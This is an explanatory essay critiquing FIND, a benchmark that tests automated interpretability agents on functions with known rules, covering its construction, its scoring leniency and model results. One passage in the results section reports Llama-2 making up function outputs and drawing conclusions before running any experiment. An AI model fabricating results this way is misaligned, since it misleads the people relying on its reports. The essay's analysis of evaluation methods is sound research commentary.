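# FIND: testing automated interpretability agents on functions with known descriptions

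## Why test interpretability methods on functions whose rules are already known?

FIND (Function INterpretation and Description) is a benchmark for AI systems that try to explain what the parts of a neural network do. Researchers at MIT and Northeastern University presented it in December 2023 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. It contains more than 2,000 small functions, each of which follows a rule that the researchers chose. An interpreter is any system that examines a function and returns a description of it. It has only black-box access, meaning it can pick inputs and see outputs but cannot read the code. A scoring procedure checks the description against the rule. Schwettmann, Shaham and colleagues (2023) call this rule the ground truth, and their case for the benchmark starts from the fact that real networks do not come with one.

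### What it means to describe a neuron

A neural network consists of many simple units, called neurons, each of which turns its inputs into a number, its activation. Training adjusts the connections between neurons until the network does its task well, without engineers deciding what each neuron does. Interpretability research tries to find out afterwards what individual neurons and larger parts of the network do. The simplest descriptions of a neuron state which inputs make its activation high. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a neuron in a scene-classification network that activates on patches of grass near animals, but not on grass with no animals nearby.

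The traditional way to reach such a description is to collect the images or sentences that activate the neuron most and look for what they have in common. A patient researcher can do this for a few dozen neurons. GPT-2 XL, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019 and a small one by later standards, has 307,200. At five minutes each, one person would need about 25,600 hours, or more than twelve working years. For the larger models in Meta's Llama 3.1 family, *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) puts the number of units to explain at hundreds of millions and possibly billions. (These units are patterns that researchers extract from the activations of many neurons at once.)

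Early automatic labellers saved human labour but could only choose from a fixed list of concepts. NetDissect (2017), for example, compared the image regions that activate a neuron with a set of labelled concepts and picked the closest match.

### Models that write the labels

Hernandez and colleagues, four of whom later worked on FIND, got rid of the list with a system called MILAN. It represents each neuron by its exemplars, in this case the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked. The team paid people to describe what such regions had in common, three people for each of about 20,000 neurons, and trained a captioning model on the answers. For a new neuron with exemplars E, MILAN searches for the description d with the highest value of

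log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the estimated probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d regardless of the neuron. The subtraction penalises phrases that would fit almost anything, and λ, which the team set to 0.2, controls the size of the penalty.

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN by comparing its descriptions with human ones on networks it had not trained on. On one of these networks, MILAN scored 0.38 and NetDissect 0.24 on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are. But the people had looked at the same 15 images as MILAN. If those images give a misleading picture of the neuron, the human description and MILAN's can match and both be wrong. Hernandez and colleagues called the comparison a sanity check, and warned that the descriptions are partial and may be noisy.

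A year later, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used a general-purpose language model, GPT-4, to explain every neuron in GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 read excerpts of text along with the neuron's activation on each token (a word or piece of a word) and wrote a short explanation. Then, using only the explanation, GPT-4 predicted the neuron's activation on each token of some test excerpts. The score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations, which is 1 if they rise and fall exactly together and around 0 if they are unrelated. Most explanations scored poorly. Over 1,000 reached 0.8 or more, but Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, give an average of 0.147 for the neurons of one layer.

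*Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023), also published in May 2023, introduced a method called SASC (Summarize and Score). It applies to anything that turns text into a number, such as a neuron or a statistical model of a brain region. A language model summarises the short phrases that draw the strongest response, then writes some sentences that fit the summary and some that do not. The score is the difference between the average responses to the two sets, in standard deviations.

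### How a wrong explanation can predict well

Scoring by prediction can show that an explanation is wrong, because it compares the explanation's predictions with the neuron's true activations. But a wrong explanation can still score well if the sample contains no inputs for which its predictions are inaccurate.

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily this happens with the scoring method of Bills and colleagues. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and GPT-4 explains it as firing on the years 2000 and 2001, so half of what the explanation covers is wrong. The score comes from the five excerpts in which the neuron fired most strongly, all of which contain "2000", and five drawn at random from the corpus. The test can catch the error only if one of the random five contains "2001". If a share p of all excerpts does,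 the chance is 1 − (1 − p)⁵, or roughly 5p. If p is one in 10,000, the test catches the error about once in 2,000 tries, and otherwise the explanation can get a perfect score. Bills and colleagues sampled this way because most neurons fire rarely, as Atkinson and Feucht point out, and a purely random sample may hold almost no activity to predict.

Huang and colleagues then audited 300 explanations that had scored at least 0.8. For each one, they asked a language model for words and phrases that the explanation covers, put these into sentences, and checked whether the neuron fired. They also searched a large corpus for text on which the neuron fired and checked whether the explanation covered it. The neurons fired on 64% of the inputs their explanations covered, and the explanations covered only 50% of the inputs that made the neurons fire. One neuron labeled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday"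 but not on "Thursday" in another test sentence. Explanations paired with random neurons predicted nothing, so GPT-4's explanations had clearly captured something real about the neurons. Within the 300, though, accuracy had a correlation of about −0.1 with the original score. That figure warrants some caution because all 300 scores came from a narrow band at the top of the scale, but the audit does show that a score of 0.8 or above doesn't guarantee an accurate explanation.

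The choice of corpus can mislead on a larger scale. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, studied neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. On text from the website Quora, the sentences that activated it most were questions about the meaning of songs. On Wikipedia, they were reports of events that opened with a date, and on novels they fitted neither pattern. The neurons in the study showed an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each across four collections of text. The study also tested random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons that nobody would expect to mean anything. Both annotators found a pattern in the ten top sentences for 82% of these directions, compared with 80% of real neurons and 14% of sets of sentences picked at random. An explainer that sees only the top sentences from one corpus will usually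 find a coherent pattern to report.

Knowing what a neuron responds to is also not enough to know how the network uses it. In its announcement of the GPT-4 work, OpenAI conceded that even high-scoring explanations might do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they only describe a correlation. Huang and colleagues tested for causation by replacing a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another and checking whether the model's answer changed as the explanation implied. They found no evidence that the neurons played the causal role the explanations suggested.

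### The case for an answer key

Schwettmann and colleagues start from the problem that nobody can look up the correct description of a real neuron. Each of the scores above therefore measures a substitute for correctness: agreement with people, prediction on a sample, or the response to invented sentences. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reviewed about twenty earlier studies and found that each used only one or two measures, typically without explaining the choice.

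The argument then turns to the explainers. GPT-4 is itself a network whose workings nobody can fully explain, and a fluent account of a neuron is no evidence that the model reached it by a sound route. The check therefore has to come from outside. Schwettmann and colleagues conclude that researchers should try a method on functions with known rules before they rely on it for real models. One of their examples is a function that returns the capital of any country, except that for countries in South America it returns "undefined". If an interpreter reports the capitals and misses the exception, it has made a definite error, and no dispute about samples or metrics can explain the error away. (The outside check is not entirely free of opaque models, since a language model also marks FIND's verbal descriptions. What stays fixed is the rule.)

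This conclusion also assumes that the constructed functions resemble what goes on in real networks. FIND models them on phenomena that others have reported, such as neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts. A reader can accept both earlier steps and still doubt that this design achieves the resemblance.

Singh and colleagues had already shown on a smaller scale why it helps to test a method against known answers. They built 54 synthetic modules, each of which responds to text on a stated topic, such as mathematics. SASC recovered the topic in 88% of cases, and in about two thirds when the responses were noisy or the phrases came from a less relevant corpus. Because they knew the topics, they could also check SASC's own score, and they found that explanations with higher scores were more often right. For real components of BERT, they had no known answers to check against. SASC's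 explanations beat human-written ones 61% of the time, but this was measured by SASC's own score. Even the 88% may overstate SASC's accuracy, since Atkinson and Feucht note that the phrases it summarised came from the same collection of datasets that supplied the topics.

Bills and colleagues also had a test with known answers, a set of 19 "neuron puzzles" built around synthetic neurons. Schwettmann and colleagues call both this set and Singh's set of modules tiny. The sets are small enough that one puzzle changes the success rate by more than five percentage points, and one module topic changes it by almost two. FIND has 2,275 functions, but only 275 of them imitate parts of a language model, and 200 of those detect concepts as Singh's modules do. FIND therefore has roughly four times as many problems of the older kind, plus 2,000 of a new kind that work on numbers or on strings of letters.

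FIND also lets the interpreter choose its own evidence. MILAN, and GPT-4 in the work of Bills and colleagues, wrote their first explanations from exemplars that someone else's procedure had chosen. A FIND function is a program that an interpreter can run as often as it likes. It can therefore be studied by what Schwettmann and colleagues call an Automated Interpretability Agent (AIA), a language model that chooses its own inputs, reads the outputs, revises its hypothesis and then writes a description. In principle, such an agent is not limited to a preselected sample, so if its hypothesis is that a neuron fires on 2000 and 2001, it can test 2001 directly.

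### Inputs and outputs only

FIND gives the interpreter only inputs and outputs, even though the owner of a real network can inspect every weight. Schwettmann and colleagues argue that describing a function from its behaviour is a step in almost every existing automated method, and the only step in some. This fits earlier methods such as NetDissect and MILAN, which treat a neuron as a function from image regions to numbers, and SASC, which requires no access to the internals. A test of this step therefore applies to many methods that otherwise have little in common.

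In an appendix, Schwettmann and colleagues concede that most interpretability work is done in a white-box setting, where the investigator can see inside the model. This is compatible with their earlier statement, which concerned only automated methods, because people still did much of the field's work by hand in 2023. OpenAI gives an example of a problem that requires white-box access, a neuron that activates on full stops. It might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might add one to a count of sentences. An investigator could tell which only by looking at the neuron's downstream connections, since its inputs and activations would be the same in both cases. Schwettmann and colleagues hoped to add white-box problems later, including parts of real circuits, which are sets of connected components that carry out a task together.

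FIND tests capabilities that it calls "necessary, but not sufficient." The final test of a method is whether it yields insights about real models that people can act on, and the benchmark does not measure that. Simple benchmarks with known answers had done much to drive progress in language models, and the researchers thought the same might happen in interpretability. Even "necessary" is a little strong, because a method that reads a network's weights could explain a circuit correctly and still be poor at guessing a sine wave from a few dozen outputs. The word fits methods that work by querying, which included nearly all the automated ones in 2023, according to the researchers.

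## How does FIND build its functions and score a description?

FIND has 1,000 functions that work on numbers, 1,000 that work on strings of letters, and 275 synthetic neural modules. In each module, a language model follows a stated rule to imitate a neuron or a larger part of a network. Each function is a separate Python script, and Schwettmann and colleagues released the set as a 2.7-megabyte download. Most of the scripts run on their own, but the modules also need a working copy of the language model.

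| Functions | Number | Example | What FIND scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric | 1,000 | max(x, 0) | Code |
| String | 1,000 | "apple" becomes "elppa" | Code and verbal description |
| Module: one concept | 140 | Is the word related to plants and botany? | Verbal description |
| Module: two concepts | 60 | Is it related to winter sports, or to plants and botany? | Verbal description |
| Module: factual relation | 75 | Country to capital | Verbal description |

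### Numbers and strings

The numeric functions start from standard formulas such as straight lines, sine waves, square roots and max(x, 0), an activation function used in many real networks. Each formula gets a random scale and offset. FIND then complicates some of them to imitate the messiness of real networks.

In about 15% of the functions, the script adds random noise to each output, so the same input can give different answers. Domain corruption also affects 15% of the functions. On part of the number line, the script returns values very close to the function's overall average instead of using the formula. That part may be an interval 5 to 20 units wide, everything outside such an interval, or everything on one side of a point. The instructions tell the interpreter that such a region may exist and ask for its bounds.

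For 15% of the functions, the researchers trained a small two-layer neural network to approximate the formula, and the interpreter queries this network. The training points lay between −100 and 100, but FIND scores answers from −128 to 128. Over a fifth of the scored range is therefore outside the training range, where the network may deviate from the formula.

The last complication is composition, which for numeric functions means adding or multiplying two simple functions. Composed functions make up 15% of the set. One example multiplies a fourth-degree polynomial by a bent line that is steeper for positive x than for negative x.

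Of the string functions, 70% are compositions, which apply one operation to the result of another. The other 30% apply a single operation, such as reversing a word, capitalising it or replacing one letter with another. Some come from Copycat, a 1990s project on analogy-making by Douglas Hofstadter and others, in which "abc" becomes "abd" when its last letter moves one place along the alphabet.

Even these small rules can be hard to tell apart. One function might reverse a word and then replace every "a" with "b", while another reverses it and then moves the last letter forward by one in the alphabet. Both turn "apple" into "elppb", so an interpreter that tries only this word can't tell which rule it is seeing. Trying "banana" would distinguish them, because the first function returns "bnbnbb" and the second returns "ananac".

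### A language model in the role of a neuron

The modules all run on Vicuna-13B, an openly available chat model built on Meta's LLaMA. For a module that detects a concept, the script sends Vicuna the interpreter's word with an instruction to answer 1 if the word is related to the concept and 0 otherwise. The script does not return Vicuna's answer itself. It returns

s = p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

where p₁ and p₀ are the weights that Vicuna gives to "1" and "0" as its answer. The output is therefore a number between 0 and 1, which resembles a neuron's activation more closely than a plain yes or no would. For the concept "road transport", "car" gives 0.98, "scooter" 0.54, "train" 0.13 and "airplane" 0.001. For the modules with two concepts, Vicuna's instruction is to answer 1 if the word is related to either.

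The relation modules turn one word into another. There are 25 basic relations, such as gemstone to colour or opera to composer, and each also has two versions with an exception, for a total of 75. The capital-city relation, for instance, has one version with an exception for South America and another with an exception for Asia. The concepts and relations come from Wikidata, a public database of facts, which is why the concepts include odd ones like "utilization and ownership" as well as more obvious ones like "chess" and "tennis".

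For numbers and strings, the script is the rule, so the ground truth is exact apart from any deliberate noise. For modules, the ground truth is an instruction that Vicuna may not follow. Schwettmann and colleagues checked this by collecting ten related words for each of the 140 single concepts. The mean output was 0.85 on these words and 0.08 on words taken from other concepts' lists. Some modules were much weaker, with "hiking" giving only 0.38 on its own related words and "proteins" 0.40. The module for "the relationship of an element to its class" gave 0.89 on related words but also 0.71 on unrelated ones, so an accurate description of its behaviour would probably not name the concept.

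Vicuna answered correctly 91.2% of the time on the relations, so an interpreter can't tell from a single query whether an odd answer is Vicuna's mistake or part of a deliberate exception. Vicuna also has biases. Schwettmann and colleagues mention that a module for mathematics might respond more strongly to men than to women. A good interpreter would report such a bias, but FIND gives no credit for it because the answer key contains only the rules and exceptions the researchers wrote.

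### Scoring code

For numeric functions, FIND runs the interpreter's code g alongside the true function f and computes a normalised squared error:

E[(f(x) − g(x))²] / E[f(x)²]

E stands for the average over x from −128 to 128. The error is 0 if the code is perfect and 1 if the code always returns zero. FIND counts an error below 0.1 as a success.

Schwettmann and colleagues print one full investigation by a GPT-4 agent that shows how much this threshold allows. The function is

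f(x) = −4.5 tanh(2π(x − 5.7)/5.9) + 5.2

The tanh term makes a smooth step, so f stays near 9.7 on the left, drops steeply around x = 5.7 and stays near 0.7 on the right. The agent queried every whole number from −50 to 50 and found the drop, with outputs of 8.05 at x = 5, 3.81 at 6 and 1.23 at 7. But it misread these results and wrote code that returns 9.7 up to x = −6, falls along a curve to 0.7 at x = 0, and stays there.

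The score for this code follows from the two formulas. (The calculations here and in the rest of the discussion of scoring are independent ones, not the researchers' own.) Between −6 and 0, the true value is still about 9.7 while the code returns 9.7 − 9((x + 6)/6)². The squared difference is 81((x + 6)/6)⁴, and its integral over this stretch is 81 × 6/5 = 97.2. To the right of 0, the code returns 0.7 although the true function does not fall until about 5.7, which adds 423.7. Everywhere else the two agree almost perfectly. The integral of f² over the whole range is 12,601.7, so the error is

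(97.2 + 423.7) / 12,601.7 ≈ 0.041

The code passes comfortably even though it puts the function's only interesting feature in the wrong place. At x = 3, it returns 0.7, while the true value is almost 9.7. It passes because the faulty stretch is only about 12 units long in a range of 256. For this function, code could place an abrupt drop about 16 units too early or too late and still pass.

The denominator, E[f²], also helps the code pass. It is large partly because f is well above zero for half the range, which is unrelated to how hard its shape is to describe. If FIND instead divided by the variance of f, which ignores its average value, the same code would score 0.101 and narrowly fail.

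The test is even more lenient for functions that grow quickly. In the polynomial example from the dataset, the bent line is 0.3 times as steep for negative x as for positive x, so the values on the negative side are about 0.3 times as large and their squares about 0.09 times as large. Code that was right for positive x but returned zero for every negative x would have an error of about 0.083 and would still pass.

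A description can likewise pass without mentioning domain corruption. For example, if the values of f(x) = x are replaced by 0 between 40 and 60, code that returns x has an error of about 0.04, below the 0.1 threshold. Schwettmann and colleagues ask the interpreter for the bounds of the corrupted interval, but they calculate the error from the code alone and leave separate scoring of the bounds as an extension for later users. They also ask for a simple description that "explains most of the function behavior", and 0.1 is a reasonable threshold for that, though a poor one for anybody who needs to know where a function changes.

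FIND tests the code for string functions more strictly. It runs the code on ten test strings and counts any output that doesn't exactly match the true one as a miss. The choice of strings still matters, because a rule that replaces "a" with "b" has no effect on a word without an "a".

### Ten multiple-choice questions

A description such as "maps countries to their capitals" can't be run like code, so FIND uses a language model to evaluate it in what it calls a unit test. The evaluator reads the interpreter's description and three examples, one from the function and two from other FIND functions of the same type, then picks the example that best fits the description. For the capital-city function, the choices might be Germany → Berlin, Germany → Europe and ruby → red. For a concept module, the evaluator sees only words, such as "Athena", "skiing" and "GPU" for Greek mythology. FIND repeats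 this with ten triplets per function, and the score is the share of correct choices.

Blind guessing would score 0.33 on average. In their worked examples, Schwettmann and colleagues mark a description as successful if it scores above that. But with only ten triplets, a guesser would get four or more right about 44% of the time, so a score of 0.4 on a single function is very weak evidence that the description is good. Chance affects averages over hundreds of functions much less.

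Schwettmann and colleagues first tried asking GPT-4 whether the interpreter's description agreed with the true one. GPT-4 treated "transportation" and "road transportation" as the same function. It also judged "maps countries to capitals" to be highly similar to the same rule with an exception for South America. They found unit tests more sensitive to such differences, because a test can include examples on which the two descriptions disagree.

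A description can miss a function's exception and still score far above chance. Suppose an interpreter finds the capital-city rule but misses the South American exception, which is the only difference between this function and the plain version. FIND sets aside two of the ten triplets for the exception, with correct answers such as Peru → undefined. The other eight concern ordinary countries, and the incomplete description is enough to get all of them right. The description therefore scores 0.8 even if the evaluator fails both exception triplets, and about 0.87 on average if it guesses on them.

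The same effect appears in the published results, where the GPT-4 agent missed the exception in almost all cases, yet its descriptions scored slightly higher on relations with exceptions than on those without. Schwettmann and colleagues attribute this to the unit test's leniency and suggest using more triplets from the corrupted region when exceptions matter.

For concept modules, the unit test can penalize an overly broad description only if a distractor also fits it. "Transportation" is too broad for a module that detects road transport, but it still points to the right answer if the choices are "bus", "poetry" and "golf". Eight of the other 139 single concepts concern transport, among them aircraft, sailing and rail transport. If FIND draws the two distractors evenly from the single concepts, about one triplet in nine will contain such a word. The evaluator would then have to guess between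 two options, so the description would lose about half a point out of ten overall. That is slightly better than GPT-4's direct grading, which showed no difference at all.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* illustrates the general problem with a neuron that responds to pets. The label "animal" fits every image that activates the neuron, so a measure that looks only at those images gives "animal" the same perfect score as "pet". To expose the error, the measure must also include images of animals that don't activate the neuron, such as a bear or a flamingo. Of the 18 measures tested, only five reliably penalised both overly broad and overly narrow labels. Any FIND distractors that would expose an overly broad label are there by chance.

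A description that names only one of a module's two concepts also scores well. If five of the ten triplets test each concept, the description leads to five correct answers and five guesses, for an average score of about 0.67.

FIND scores the string functions both ways, which allows a rough comparison. The GPT-4 agent got 0.23 for its code by exact match and 0.82 for its verbal descriptions by unit test. Part of this gap may arise because the agent sometimes understood a rule but programmed it badly, and because guessing earns 0.33 on the unit test and almost nothing on exact match. But Schwettmann and colleagues also say that the unit test is more forgiving of vague descriptions and small errors.

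### Can the evaluator be trusted?

Schwettmann and colleagues used a copy of Vicuna-13B as the evaluator, after fine-tuning it (training it further) on this one task. They decided against GPT-4 because of the cost, and because OpenAI retires old versions of its models, which would make the scores impossible to reproduce. To create the training data, they had GPT-4 read the code of every string function and module and describe each one. They then turned these descriptions into 30,000 training triplets with the correct answers marked.

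They then gave several evaluators the true descriptions, with which a perfect evaluator would always choose correctly.

| Functions | Vicuna before fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Fine-tuned Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strings | 0.345 | 0.680 | 0.900 | 0.956 |
| Concepts | 0.390 | 0.955 | 0.964 | 0.981 |
| Relations | 0.400 | 0.888 | 0.952 | 0.998 |

Vicuna did little better than guessing before fine-tuning and outperformed GPT-4 afterward. But it was fine-tuned on descriptions of FIND's own functions, the same ones that appear in this check. Its high scores show that it learned to match these descriptions to examples, but not how it would handle a function it had never seen or a partly wrong description, which is mostly what it has to judge in practice.

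A comparison with people gives better evidence on wrong descriptions. Schwettmann and colleagues hired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to take the same unit tests on descriptions that the GPT-4 interpreter had written. They sampled 25 functions from each subcategory of modules and assigned three people to each triplet. The rank correlation between the people's scores and the evaluator's, which is 1 when both rank the functions identically, was 0.904 for concepts and 0.89 for relations. The average scores were also close, at 0.708 for people and 0.660 for the evaluator on concepts, and 0.700 and 0.715 on relations.

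So on the modules, the evaluator is a fair substitute for a person taking the same test. The comparison left out the string functions because they might require special expertise, and these make up 1,000 of the 1,275 functions that rely on the evaluator. GPT-4 wrote the practice descriptions and the ones in this comparison, so the evaluator was judging a familiar style. Since the people saw the same triplets, their agreement doesn't show whether the triplets were too easy.

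Later research on other fine-tuned evaluators gives some reason for caution. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024) examined four models that other groups had trained to grade chatbot answers. One of them, JudgeLM, also started from Vicuna. On its own test set, it agreed with the reference verdicts 82% of the time, close to GPT-4's 84%. On conversations with several turns, a format it had not trained on, it agreed with them 49% of the time, compared with 67% for GPT-4. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning had turned the models into classifiers for a specific task.

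FIND's evaluator performs only one task, in the format it was trained on, so a drop like JudgeLM's need not affect the published scores. The risk is greater for anyone who extends the benchmark. Schwettmann and colleagues designed FIND to accept new functions over time, but the evaluator's near-perfect accuracy applies only to the existing ones. A researcher who adds a new family of modules would have to check the evaluator on them, and perhaps retrain it, before comparing the new scores with the old.

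## How well did language-model agents describe the functions?

Schwettmann and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 and the 13-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Meta's Llama-2 as interpreters. GPT-4 did best in every category, but it wrote acceptable code for only a third of the numeric functions. On the concept modules, it did much worse on its own than when given a few well-chosen examples. These are all 2023 models, so their scores are not reliable estimates of what current models can do.

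### What the interpreters had to work with

Nobody intervened once a run had started. The model had a command that ran the function's script on any inputs it listed, and the run ended when the model wrote its final description.

For the synthetic neural modules, the researchers compared three conditions. An agent working alone had to come up with every input itself. In the MILAN condition, the model wrote its description from the function's outputs for ten exemplars. In the combined condition, an agent started from the same ten exemplars and could then run its own experiments. For numbers and strings, the researchers report results only for agents working alone.

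*A Function Interpretation Benchmark for Evaluating Interpretability Methods* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the FIND paper, reproduces the prompts, which contain quite a lot of information about the complications to expect. Nobody studying a real neuron gets this information. The numeric prompt states that outputs could be noisy, that the function may combine several operations, and that it may behave differently inside some interval. The prompt for concept modules states that a high output means the word is associated with a concept, and that there may be more than one concept.

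The prompt for relations includes a warning that the rule may fail for some inputs, an instruction to say which ones, and a suggestion to try "places, events, and people". Of the 25 basic relations, 19 take a place or a person as input, so an agent that follows this suggestion will usually try the right kind of word from the start.

### A mostly successful investigation

The GPT-4 agent's work on the "road transport" module is an example of the method working well. The agent first tested "cat", "dog", "fish", "tree", "car" and "house". "Car" returned 0.98 and the rest returned almost zero. It then tested four words for emotions, along with "bicycle", which returned 0.41, and "airplane", which returned 0.001. These results suggested that the module responded to transport other than air travel.

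The third batch contained "bus" (0.98), "train" (0.13) and "boat" (0.0004). It also contained "walking", "running" and "swimming", whose near-zero outputs ruled out movement in general. Finally, the agent tried more vehicles. "Motorcycle" returned 0.95 and "scooter" 0.54, while "helicopter" and "submarine" returned about 0.001. After 25 words in four batches, the agent concluded that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles.

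The agent experimented sensibly, since each batch followed up on the last and included words that could have proved its current guess wrong. But its conclusion was slightly off, even given the results it had. The function returned 0.13 for "train", which fits "road transport" better than "ground transportation" because a train is a ground vehicle but not a road vehicle. The agent also never tried a word like "highway", so it had no good reason to limit the description to vehicles.

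The agent was also lucky that one of its first six words was "car". If the concept had been "arachnids and arachnology", which is also in FIND, the agent would probably have learned nothing from those six words.

### Scores for agents working alone

| Model | Numbers (code) | Strings (code) | Strings (unit test) | Concepts (unit test) | Relations (unit test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
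| GPT-3.5 | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

GPT-4 scored 0.56 on concepts in the unit test, where guessing earns 0.33. An interpreter would get about the same score if it described only a third of the concepts perfectly and gave uninformative descriptions of the others.

Llama-2 scored at chance on strings and concepts, often because it never carried out the experiment. In one run on the module for journalism, the 13B model made up outputs of 0.8 for "dog", 0.4 for "tree", 0.6 for "car" and 0.3 for "house". In the same message, before the function had returned anything, it concluded that the function was selective for "objects and physical entities". The researchers tried several prompts to prevent this and kept the one that worked best, which told the model that it must run the function.

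On average, GPT-4 interacted with a function 4.1 times per run, GPT-3.5 2.1 times and each Llama-2 model 1.4 times. One interaction can cover many inputs, as in the road transport example. Llama-2's scores alone are therefore better evidence of whether it could use the command than of whether it could work out a rule from data.

The researchers don't discuss an oddity in the relation scores. Both Llama-2 models beat GPT-3.5, and their scores of 0.46 and 0.47 are too far above the 0.33 expected from guessing to be luck over 750 multiple-choice questions. One possible explanation is that a vague description, perhaps one that only mentions places or people, is enough to rule out some wrong answers. If so, an uninformed interpreter can score above 0.33 on relations, and GPT-4's 0.78 is less impressive than it seems.

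### Did it help to choose the inputs?

The reason to use an agent is that it can choose its own evidence. The module results allow an imperfect test of whether this helps.

| Model | Concepts: alone | Concepts: exemplars only | Concepts: both | Relations: alone | Relations: exemplars only | Relations: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
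| Llama-2 70B | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

Every model did far better on concepts with ten fixed exemplars than alone. On relations, three of the four did slightly better alone, by 0.01 to 0.04, while GPT-3.5 did much worse alone. The table gives no margins of error, and differences of a few hundredths over 75 functions could easily be due to chance.

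However, the researchers drew two of the ten exemplars from a list of inputs that people had associated with the function, and the other eight were distractors. For the concept "climate", that list includes "humidity", "temperature" and "atmosphere". A model that sees high outputs for two such words and low outputs for eight unrelated words already has most of the answer, whereas an agent working alone has to think of a relevant word before it can learn anything.

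The gap between 0.56 and 0.89 mostly shows how much two relevant words help, not that passive reading is better than experimenting. In defence of the design, the real MILAN normally uses good exemplars too. But MILAN has to find them by searching a large collection of images, while FIND's exemplars came from people who knew the answer.

Schwettmann and colleagues draw a similar lesson, that the agents' search was too narrow. Language models tend to begin with simple words such as "apple", "dog" and "car", which reveal nothing about a module for The New York Times. The GPT-3.5 results support this explanation, because the model could apparently name a concept easily once it had a couple of words that belonged to it. Alone, it scored 0.39 on concepts, but when it started with exemplars it scored 0.88, almost the same as GPT-4.

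Comparing the exemplars-only condition with the exemplars-plus-experiments condition is a fairer way to measure the value of experiments, because both start from the same ten inputs. For GPT-4, experiments raised the score on relations from 0.74 to 0.92 but left the score on concepts at 0.89. A higher score on concepts was possible, since the evaluator is almost always right when it has the true description. For the other models, the change ranged from a loss of 0.03 to a gain of 0.07.

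Relations may have benefited more because two examples often fit several rules. For example, one FIND relation maps a country to its highest elevation, and another maps a country to the height of its tallest skyscraper. Both return a number, so an interpreter might need examples from several more countries to tell them apart.

These results only partly support the introduction's description of the best agent as "out-performing non-interactive methods". An agent that starts with exemplars beats the non-interactive method on relations but only ties with it on concepts. Averaged over all 275 modules, GPT-4 scored about 0.62 when it chose its own inputs, 0.85 when it was only given exemplars, and 0.90 when it started with exemplars and then chose further inputs. The paper's basic method, in which the agent has to find its own inputs, therefore did clearly worse than the non-interactive one. The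 results section oddly calls the rise from 0.56 to 0.89 a "small improvement", though it is the largest difference in GPT-4's results on the modules.

*AI agents help explain other AI systems*, a news article from MIT's computer science and AI laboratory (CSAIL), goes further and claims that the agents outperform "existing interpretability approaches". But the researchers compared the agents only with language models reading fixed exemplars, and they report no FIND scores for the original MILAN system or for SASC.

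### Missed exceptions

The agents were worst at local detail. The GPT-4 agent missed almost all the exceptions in relations, despite the warning in the prompt. Schwettmann and colleagues report that it described relations with exceptions much as it described the versions without exceptions.

The researchers think limited sampling was the likely cause. In MIT CSAIL's article, Tamar Rott Shaham, one of the paper's two lead authors, gives the same reason for the agents' trouble with noisy or irregular regions. This is plausible for a small exception such as South America, since an agent could easily try five countries and none of them be South American.

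That explanation is less convincing for some of the others. One FIND function maps politicians to their parties, with an exception for men, and another maps animals to their habitats, with an exception for animals that live on land. An agent that tries a handful of politicians or animals would almost certainly come across these exceptions. Perhaps they were among the few that the agent did find. Or perhaps Vicuna, the model that runs the modules, sometimes ignored the instruction to make an exception, in which case the agent had no exception to find. The researchers report Vicuna's average accuracy on relations, but not its accuracy on the exceptions.

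With numeric functions, an agent could have avoided the problem by testing evenly spaced inputs. A corrupted interval is at least five units wide, so testing every fifth number from −125 to 125 is sure to hit it at least once. That takes only 51 values, and the GPT-4 agent tested 101 in a single command when it investigated the tanh function. Better sampling would not have fixed every mistake, though, because the agent misread the tanh outputs it already had.

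### Where does 48% come from?

The most quotable result in the paper is that the best agent "fails to adequately describe 48% of functions". MIT CSAIL's article rounds this to "almost half". Schwettmann and colleagues don't show how they calculated it, and the published scores lead to quite different totals depending on how one combines them. These are the failure rates for the GPT-4 agent working alone:

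| Score used for strings | Every function counts equally | Every category counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Code (0.23) | 68% | 52.5% |
| Unit test (0.82) | 42% | 38% |

The four categories are numbers, strings, concepts and relations. The choice of string score matters most when every function counts equally, because strings make up 44% of the benchmark. Giving the agent starting exemplars on the modules changes the totals in that column only slightly, to 65% and 39%. None of these calculations gives 48%. The closest is 52.5%, which corresponds to a success rate of 47.5%, but that may be a coincidence.

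Treating any of these totals as a share of functions is also a problem, because an average unit-test score of 0.56 could come from many mediocre descriptions or from a mixture of excellent and useless ones. The researchers may have reached 48% by counting the functions that met some threshold. Someone else could attempt such a count using the released dialogues, but would first have to decide how good a verbal description must be to count as adequate. Until someone does this, it's safer to quote the scores for each category than the headline number.

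### No newer scores

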